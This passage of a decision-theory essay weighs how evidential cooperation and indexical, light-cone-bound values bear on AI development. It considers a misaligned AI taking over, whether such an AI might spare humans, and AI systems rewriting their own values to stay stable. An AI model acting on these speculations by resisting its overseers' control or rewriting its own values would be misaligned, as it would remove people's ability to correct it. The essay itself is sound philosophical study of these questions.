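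A successor might also check whether people deserved help in return. In another of Finnveden's examples, Alice can pay $1 to send Carol $3, and Bob can do the same for Alice. There is an even chance that Alice's choice fully determines Bob's and an even chance that it has no influence on him. The same goes, independently, for Carol's influence on Alice. If everyone pays without checking, Alice can expect to gain 50 cents. If each can spend 10 cents to find out whether the person they would pay has influence over them, and pays only if so, Alice's expected gain rises to 90 cents, because she pays only half the time but Bob still pays her whenever her choice influences his. Similarly, an AI could study how closely people's thinking had resembled its own, and help them in return only if it found a real resemblance.

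None of these grounds seems likely to raise q above one half on present evidence, though nobody has a good way to estimate q. A promise that people can enforce would help Ann most, because it doesn't depend on how the AI reasons about evidence or on its view of decisions made before it existed. The other two grounds would need a very large return.

### What Finnveden concludes about AI development

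Finnveden writes for people with universe-wide values, and his advice doesn't depend on their getting anything in return. He thinks the most important consequence of caring more about aliens' values is plausibly that people should try harder to influence how an AI from Earth treats alien civilisations, whether or not it could ever meet them. He estimates that ECL makes it about 1.5 to 10 times as valuable to get a misaligned AI to treat those civilisations better.

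The estimate comes from a simple model. Let v(i) be the overlap between our universe-wide values and those of civilisation i, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let f be the average overlap. Without ECL, a benefit of 1 unit to a random civilisation is worth f to us. Let c(i) be our influence on civilisation i. If we choose to help our own values by x units, each civilisation is more likely by c(i) to help its own values by x, and the total is worth the sum of c(i) × v(i) × x. If we help a random civilisation by 1 unit, the others are more likely to do likewise, and the total is worth the sum of c(i) × f. ECL therefore multiplies the value of helping a random civilisation by the sum of c(i) divided by the sum of c(i) × v(i), which is the same as

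1 + (1 − f)/f × b/a.

Here a is our average influence on other civilisations, weighted by how much their values overlap with ours, and b is the same average weighted by how much their values differ from ours.

Finnveden thinks there is a one in three chance that he will end up with simple values, which a third of evolved civilisations with universe-wide values would share. Otherwise he expects to have complex values, under which benefits to such civilisations would count for 10% as much as benefits to his own. That makes f about 18%. He feels "pretty clueless" about b/a but guesses one third. These figures give a multiplier of about 2.5, which raises the weight of a benefit to a random civilisation from 18% to about 45% of the weight of a benefit to one's own values.

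Finnveden says the numbers are obviously terrible, and the result depends heavily on them. If b/a were one tenth, the multiplier would be about 1.5. If f were 5% and b/a stayed at one third, it would be about 7. If we had almost no influence on agents with other values, as DiGiovanni suspects may be the case, it would be close to 1. A commenter also objected that one of the sources Finnveden cites on b/a does little to support a high figure for b. The source argues for betting that one's choices correlate with those of agents who aren't exact copies, but such agents could still share one's values.

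This calculation leaves out distant misaligned AIs. Finnveden thinks including them would at most double the value of these interventions, because he doesn't expect them to outnumber evolved civilisations by much and he finds the case for cooperating with them weaker.

Finnveden also considers whether ECL makes an AI takeover less bad, since the AI would promote values that some distant agents share. He expects this to reduce the value of preventing misalignment by less than half. Humans and AIs may be too different for ECL to apply, and a misaligned AI might have neither universe-wide values nor any interest in ECL. A more ambitious idea is to build AI so that, if it turns out misaligned, it is more likely to want things that distant misaligned AIs would approve of. He finds it very hard to tell which such changes would do good and which would do harm.

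For aligned AI, he would mostly leave these questions to a wiser future civilisation. He worries mainly about mistakes made before then. Evidential reasoners can influence only what they haven't yet learned, so an AI could lose influence by learning too much too soon, or make unwise commitments to avoid that loss. He suggests it may be good to keep early AI systems from thinking about such topics until they and we are more competent.

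### What someone with local values can accept

Ann can't use the multiplier, because it compares benefits to distant civilisations with benefits that are themselves mostly distant, and she cares only about benefits in her own light cone. Finnveden's model has so many terms that he ignores the one for our own civilisation, which is the only one that counts for Ann. If a benefit outside her light cone has no value to her, making it ten times larger doesn't change that.

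| Conclusion | Universe-wide values | Purely local values |
|---|---|---|
| Make AI treat unreachable civilisations better | Accept, and give it more weight because of ECL | Accept only if someone nearby will pay enough |
| Make AI get on with civilisations it meets | Accept, and give it more weight because of ECL | Accept, because conflict would do damage here |
| Keep early AI from making rash commitments | Accept | Accept if the costs would fall here |
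| Worry slightly less about AI takeover | Accept, as a minor effect | Reject |
| Worry slightly less about other causes of extinction | Accept, as a minor effect | Usually reject |

The last row depends on what Ann values inside her light cone. If humanity died out, aliens would settle some of the space that humans would have reached first. Finnveden once estimated that only about a third of that space would stay out of the aliens' reach. If there is also only a one in three chance that intelligence fails to evolve again on Earth, about a tenth would stay empty. Someone who cared about other species' values exactly as much as her own would then value preventing extinction about a tenth as much as someone who didn't care about them at all. (Finnveden thinks the real effect of ECL is less than a factor of two.) Without ECL, Ann has a reason to count the aliens if she wants her light cone to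 contain happy beings of any kind, but not if she wants it to contain people.

Ann could also gain if an AI accepts ECL, even if she has done nothing to earn it. Finnveden suggests that such an AI might treat people better, for example by leaving them a utopia the size of a solar system when it would otherwise have killed them. It would do so because distant agents wanted it to, and Ann could benefit without sharing those agents' values.

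The distant agents would have to value the survival of young civilisations specifically, above anything else the AI could do with the same resources. General goodwill isn't enough, because an agent who wants as many happy beings as possible might prefer the AI to take the solar system apart and use the material to support more of them. But even a very small demand could be enough. If the AI spent a thousandth of its resources on what distant agents wanted, and a thousandth of that on sparing people like us, our share would be one part in a million, or a thousand galaxies out of a billion.

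So Ann may have a reason to make an AI interested in ECL if people are going to lose control of it. If they keep control, she has the opposite reason, because whatever the AI uses to satisfy distant agents' wishes is no longer available for hers. Suppose there is a 30% chance that people lose control, in which case an interest in ECL saves her a millionth of the light cone's value, and a 70% chance that they keep it, in which case it loses her a thousandth. Her expected loss is far larger than her expected gain, so she should oppose the plan. But people who still control an AI can tell it to stop acting on ECL. If Ann could count on them to do that, only the expected gain of 0.3 millionths would be left, and she should support the plan as long as carrying it out used up less value than that.

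## Whether indexical values survive reflection

Ann's values have stayed the same in every case so far. But people sometimes reconsider their values, and an agent who could rewrite her own might not keep them. If Ann would stop caring only about her own light cone as soon as she had the power to, she could end up with a reason to act for places outside it. Indexical values are especially open to such revision because they can give an agent goals that conflict with those of her future selves.

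### An egoist before and after copying

Wei Dai raises the problem in *Where do selfish values come from?* and gives an example in the comments. Ann is selfish, and someone is about to make a copy of her. Afterwards, one of the two resulting people will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for herself and 2 units for the other. Both will remember being Ann, and before the copying she cares about them equally, so she wants the chooser to pick the 2 units for the other. But the chooser will care only about her own pleasure, so she will take the 1 unit.

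Correlated decisions don't help, because only one successor has a decision to make. Ann therefore has a reason to bind both successors in advance. She might sign a contract that penalises whoever takes the 1 unit, or arrange for each successor to care about the other as much as about herself.

An agent is *reflectively consistent* if, judging by her own standards, she would not want to change the way she makes decisions. Ann's selfishness fails this test because "me" refers to one person before the copying and to either of two people after it. An impartial agent passes it here, since she would give away the 2 units both before and after the copying. A patriot who cares about one fixed region has no conflict with her copy either, because both want the same region to flourish.

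### The counterfactual mugging

A similar conflict can arise without any copying. Vladimir Nesov set out the original counterfactual mugging in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest and extremely reliable predictor, tells Ann that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks her for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would hand over the $100 after tails.

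Before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000, or $4,950, and refusing had an expected value of zero. Now that the coin has landed tails, paying just loses her $100. Nesov rules out the easy justifications for paying. Ann first hears of the offer after the toss, so she can't have signed a contract. She will never meet Omega again, so she can't be building a reputation. The coin also lands tails in nearly every Everett branch, so she can't say she is paying to benefit a real Ann elsewhere.

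Ann can care partly about what would have happened. Suppose she values a dollar she would have had after heads at a fraction w of a dollar she actually has. She should pay if w × 10,000 is more than 100, so a weight of just over 1% is enough. Dai also considers a version in which the prize is only $101. Ann would then need a weight of more than 99%, so she could refuse even if she cared almost as much about the other outcome as about the actual one.

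Commenters on Nesov's post imagined another predictor, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If Ann has a chance p of meeting this predictor and a chance 1 − p of meeting Omega, a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p. Paying is better only if p is below about 33%. So an updateless agent still has to judge which predictors she was likely to meet, using the beliefs she held before she met one.

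### When both results lead to a request

In the original version, someone who refuses can say that the $10,000 would have gone to a person who doesn't exist. Two later writers independently proposed a symmetric version that makes this harder to say. Omega tosses a coin, tells Ann the result and asks her for $100 whichever way it landed. Omega then gives her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid after the other result.

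| Ann's policy | What she gains after heads | What she gains after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only after heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only after tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

Ann is in a prisoner's dilemma with the Ann who would have seen the coin land the other way. An agent who ignores her counterfactual self never pays and gets nothing however the coin lands, whereas an agent who takes that self into account gets $9,900 either way.

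One critic replied that a selfish agent can pay here without caring about anyone else. What she does after heads is good evidence about what she would have done after tails, and Omega's payment to *her* depends on that. She should pay if paying raises by more than one percentage point the chance that she would have paid after the other result. In the original version she has no such reason, because her payment never brings the actual Ann anything.

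A defender of the argument suggested weakening the link between the two decisions by having Omega ask for $200 after tails and $100 after heads, so that being willing to pay one amount wouldn't guarantee being willing to pay the other. But with $10,000 at stake, an influence of two percentage points would justify paying the $200, so she would refuse only if the decisions were almost unrelated. The symmetric version is therefore strong evidence against treating each decision in isolation, but much weaker evidence against indexical values.

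Abram Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* separates "all-upside" cases, in which an updateless agent does better in the situation she is actually in, from "mixed-upside" cases, in which the benefit goes to other possible selves. The symmetric version is an all-upside case, and the original is a mixed-upside one. Demski finds it plausible that the two kinds of case need different mechanisms, with mixed-upside cases requiring more compromise.

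Another argument for paying is that the payer can guarantee herself a gain, even in the original version. If Ann knows in advance that Omega will toss the coin, she can bet $5,050 on tails at even odds and plan to pay. She then gains $10,000 − $5,050 after heads or $5,050 − $100 after tails, which is $4,950 either way. An agent who plans to refuse can't guarantee herself a gain by betting. But the argument only works if Ann knows about the offer beforehand, and in that case even a selfish agent would commit herself to paying.

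### Values that an updateless agent cannot have

In the usual formulation of updateless decision theory, an agent assigns a number U(w) to each complete history w of the world. Like the knowledge of Lewis's two gods, the history covers everything that happens to everyone but doesn't specify which person the agent is. To have indexical values, the agent would need a function u(w, i), where i is her position in w. In *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024), DiGiovanni calls a world paired with a position in it a "centered world".

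Suppose a world contains two light cones, one worth 3 and the other worth 8, with Ann in the first and her exact copy in the second. If their values are local and indexical, Ann values this world at 3 and her copy values it at 8. If they are updateless, they must both give it the same value. One exposition of updateless decision theory, *Another attempt to explain UDT*, says of someone who wakes up without knowing what day it is, "You're all your copies at once." Ann could use the total, 11, the average, 5.5, or 3 if her values name the first light cone in particular. Dai stresses that she doesn't have to weight all copies equally. But she can't start by counting both light cones and then drop the second on learning that she lives in the first.

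The theory therefore avoids any conflict between Ann and her successors by excluding the values that cause it. Dai lists this exclusion among the theory's unsolved problems, because humans seem to have indexical values and he doesn't know what they should do about them. Going back to causal decision theory doesn't satisfy him, because anyone who followed it and could rewrite herself would have an incentive to stop following it. He also doubts whether updateless theories are on the right track. If they aren't, their lack of room for indexical values hardly refutes those values.

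### Freezing or rewinding

Dai considers three ways to build a selfish agent. The agent could value what it perceives, as AIXI does, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises the reward it receives. It could have a fixed, detailed description of itself and want whoever fits the description to do well. Or it could start out caring about everyone and, each time it observes something, stop caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing.

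On Dai's account, the perceiving agent and the narrowing agent both refuse to pay Omega, so neither is reflectively consistent. The agent with the fixed description is consistent, but humans aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves. One commenter answered that a brain needs only a way of pointing to itself, like a file location stored on a computer, which refers to whatever that computer keeps there. This explains well how people come to care about themselves in particular, but it doesn't make their values stable, because the same location stored on a second computer refers to a different file.

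The narrowing agent is less selfish than she sounds, because she still cares about exact duplicates in other light cones until their experiences differ from hers. If Ann's values worked like this, she would have something to gain from distant agents who could help those duplicates.

If Ann found that her values had been narrowing in this way, she would have to decide how to respond. An AI that judged its values only by those same values would freeze them to prevent further narrowing. But Dai thinks people judge themselves by something else, which he calls "normativity" or "philosophy" and describes as mysterious. Ann might conclude that the narrowing itself was a mistake and rewind her values to an earlier point. If she rewound them to before her first observation, she would no longer be selfish at all. Or she might keep her unstable values because she would rather not have an alien way of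 making decisions. Dai didn't choose between these options, and in 2024 he wrote that his view was still essentially the same.

### Whether rational agents would care about their copies

In a reply to Dai, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, says that it is always sensible to commit in advance to caring about one's copies, and that failing to do so is irrational. She compares this failure to inconsistent time discounting.

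*Updateless Decision Theory*, an introduction to the subject, explains this kind of discounting with an example. A person thinks $100 in one week is as good as $200 in two weeks. Suppose she divides each sum by the number of weeks she has to wait. When the $100 is 52 weeks away and the $200 is 53 weeks away, their values are about 1.9 and 3.8, so she wants to wait for the $200. When the waits have shrunk to half a week and a week and a half, the values are 200 and about 133, so she takes the $100, which her earlier self would have wanted to prevent.

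Kosoy accepts that people may really have such conflicts. She regards both kinds as disagreements between copies of one agent, separated by time in one case and by space in the other. She thinks rational agents should be able to negotiate with themselves until they act as one.

This is most convincing before the copying, when one person can still set terms for both successors. Once they have separated, the successor with the choice would lose 1 unit by accepting those terms and get nothing back. If their light cones don't overlap, they can't negotiate. Kosoy would then have to say that the chooser should keep to terms she *would* have accepted earlier, and an agent with indexical values can deny this.

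Another of Dai's readers asked whether non-indexical values are any more stable in an agent who updates on what she learns. The counterfactual mugging suggests that they aren't. Suppose a coin lands tails, and Omega asks an impartial doctor to give up one dose of a cure. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her 100 doses, provided it had predicted that she would agree to give one up after tails. Before the flip, she would have committed herself to agreeing. Once she knows that the coin landed tails, giving up the dose would let one patient die and save nobody, so she refuses if she updates.

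| Agent | The choice after copying | The original counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish and indexical, updates | Takes 1 unit, against her earlier wishes | Refuses, against her earlier wishes |
| Impartial, updates | Gives 2 units, as she wished earlier | Refuses, against her earlier wishes |
| Impartial, updateless | Gives 2 units, as she wished earlier | Pays, as she wished earlier |

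So the mugging is a problem for any agent who updates, whatever she values. The copying example is better evidence of a problem specific to indexical values, because an impartial agent in that example can update and still do what she wanted to do beforehand.

A third reply is meant to remove the conflict while keeping a kind of selfishness. It gives the original person priority, so that anyone unsure whether she is the original or a copy serves the original. In Dai's example, the original takes the 1 unit if she is the chooser, and the copy gives the original 2 units if the copy is the chooser. Everyone then agrees on what should happen. But if each is equally likely to be the chooser, this rule produces 1.5 units on average, while a rule that the chooser always gives produces 2. If Ann cares equally about both successors beforehand, she should prefer the rule of always giving. The priority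 rule also requires the copy to care more about the original than about herself, which is odd for a theory of selfishness.

The rule also requires an original. The person who suggested it thought one could usually be found somewhere in the past. That may be true when someone makes a copy in a laboratory. But two Anns who came into existence independently on opposite sides of an event horizon have no original, and when an Everett branch splits, neither resulting Ann has a better claim to being the original.

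### An agent who never made the commitment

Suppose Ann had never thought about any of this before Omega appeared. She can admit that she would have wanted to commit herself, but point out that she didn't.

Dai encountered this answer when discussing a case with a bomb. Ann has to take one of two boxes. The right box costs her a little and the left box is free, but a predictor puts a bomb in the left box if it expects her to take the right one. The predictor makes its prediction by simulating Ann seeing a bomb in the left box. If Ann had committed to taking the left box regardless, the simulated Ann would take it, the predictor would leave the bomb out, and the real Ann would get the free box safely.

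But now she sees a bomb. If she is simulated, the simulation will end as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, the left box will burn her. With indexically selfish values, she should take the right box. Dai agreed that such a person could defend her choice by saying she had made no commitment. He wasn't sure how to reply, unless someone could show something wrong with indexically selfish values themselves.

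DiGiovanni defends a similar position. He argues that a loss foreseeable from some earlier standpoint is irrelevant to an agent who never occupied that standpoint. He draws on the philosopher Brian Hedden's *time-slice rationality*, which holds that when we judge rationality, we should treat the stages of one person's life much as we treat different people. When two strangers defect in a prisoner's dilemma and both end up worse off, we don't conclude that they must be irrational. Hedden would say the same of Ann on Monday and Ann on Tuesday. In a later essay, *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni writes that this idea captures his doubts about whether rationality requires a person's choices to be consistent over time.

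This is easier to accept about copies in separate light cones than about the days of an ordinary life, which are connected by memories, plans and lasting concerns. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice*, inconsistent choices may be inevitable for someone so fragmented over time that she has no large, continuing concerns. Two successors who each want only their own region to flourish, and who can never meet again, seem at least as fragmented.

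*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* gives a reason this dispute has lasted so long. Academic philosophers and the writers on LessWrong, the forum where much of the work on updateless theories appeared, seem to have different aims. If the LessWrong theories are about which commitments to make, as the title suggests, both sides can be right about Ann. She should have committed to paying if she had had the chance, but since she didn't commit, she should keep her $100.

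### Which earlier self has authority

DiGiovanni thinks that someone who foresees such cases should commit to being updateless from that moment on, using the probabilities she holds at the time. She can still take account of everything she learned before then.

In the comments on DiGiovanni's defence, Dai replied that agents who can rewrite themselves will often have reason to make themselves stop updating on their own position, so most agents at most times will descend from ones who did. He found it odd that hardly any agents would be updating this way if it is correct. DiGiovanni answered that those agents have predecessors who bound them not to update and he doesn't, so what is best for them may not be best for him.

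Dai also asked why the moment of change should matter so much. Suppose a man resolves today to become updateless once he has worked out the philosophy, and to use today's probabilities when he does. He might then reflect that he would have made the same resolution at fifteen if he had known about the idea. His not knowing looks like a historical accident, which he could correct by acting as if he had known. DiGiovanni saw no mistake to correct from the man's present point of view. Another commenter asked whether anyone would want their ten-year-old self to have had the power to lock in their values.

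The choice of moment matters a great deal for someone with local values, because the earlier the moment, the less Ann knew about where she was and the more light cones could have been hers.

### How far a commitment would extend Ann's concern

Two selfish copies have conflicting goals as soon as they exist, but two copies who each care about their own light cone may agree for a long time, because they share nearly all of it. Their goals diverge only if they travel apart. Suppose Ann sends them in opposite directions, at almost the speed of light, to settle galaxies that are each 12 billion light years away on today's map. Each copy could reach 16.5 billion light years at the start, so it can go only about 4.5 billion further once it arrives. The copies are then 24 billion light years apart on the same map, and their light cones no longer overlap. Ann could reach both regions when she sent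 the copies and wanted both to flourish, but each copy now cares only about its own region.

This conflict is usually harmless, because neither copy can help the other's region, whatever she cares about. It matters when a third party's behaviour depends on both copies. Suppose Bea can affect region 2 but not region 1, and she cares about outcomes everywhere. She can predict both copies, and she will do 5 units of good in region 2 only if both will serve her values. Serving Bea's values would leave each copy's own region worse off by one unit.

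Before sending the copies, Ann counts both regions, so the arrangement is worth 5 − 1 − 1 = 3 to her. Once the copy in region 1 has arrived, taking part would lose her 1 and gain her nothing, so she will refuse unless Ann has bound her. If Ann binds her by making her care about region 2, the copy will have a reason to act for an outcome outside her own light cone.

The same holds if Ann creates no copies but can't tell which of two existing duplicates she is. If regions 1 and 2 are equally likely to be hers, a policy of serving Bea is worth ½ × (−1) + ½ × (5 − 1), or 1.5. She should commit to it before she finds out. If she waits and learns she lives in region 1, the policy is worth −1 to her.

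But suppose Bea's help would go to region 3, where nobody has Ann's evidence and where Ann will never send a successor. Serving Bea is then worth −1 to Ann both before and after Ann learns where she is, so she has no incentive to commit to it.

| When Ann commits herself | Light cones she would count afterwards |
|---|---|
| Before she sends copies to two regions | Those of both copies |
| While she could be either of two duplicates | Those of both duplicates |
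| Before a coin toss decides where she will live | The one she gets and the one she might have had |
| Before her first observation | Every light cone with someone in it whom she might have been |

Ann can be in the situations in the first three rows. If she committed herself today, she would count the light cones of everyone who has exactly her present evidence, even after their lives diverged from hers. In an infinite universe there could be infinitely many of these people, though they would be a tiny proportion of all agents. Distant cooperators could then serve her values if they could affect one of those light cones. Whether this was worth anything to her would depend on how strongly she influenced those cooperators and how she handled infinite totals, as it does for people with universe-wide values.

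Nobody is ever in the situation in the last row. Ann can only imagine it and ask what she would have wanted there.

If an agent's local values concern a fixed region, copying her creates no conflict between the copies and doesn't extend her values beyond that region. If she updates on what she learns, she can still regret her choices in a counterfactual mugging, but the remedy would be to commit to a policy that serves the same region.

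### Changing one's values and acting on them

Someone may have good reason to take a pill that would make her enjoy running, but until she takes it, she has no reason to go running for the enjoyment. Similarly, Ann has an incentive to make her successors care about other light cones, but this doesn't give her, or a successor she failed to bind, a reason to act as if they already did. The copy in region 1 who cares only about region 1 would be worse off by her own values if she served Bea, even though Ann would have been glad to change those values.

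Whether Ann can make the change also matters. Dai points out that people probably can't make such commitments binding without some futuristic technology for modifying themselves. An AI that could edit its own code might find it much easier. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) examines when agents keep their properties over time and sketches results for several versions of updateless decision theory. If AI systems rewrite themselves to remain stable, they may be less likely than people to keep values that change with each new observation.

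Even if Ann, who cares only about her own light cone, can rewrite her values, her incentive to do so is limited, because she approves of a change only if it serves the values she has when she makes it. Those values give her reason to protect people she may become, or may already be, but not to start caring about strangers in light cones that could never have been hers. To care about those strangers, she would have to adopt the values of a standpoint she never occupied. She might do that because she came to believe that where she happens to be shouldn't affect what she cares about. But that would be a judgment about which values are right, which she can't reach by asking what would best serve the values she has.
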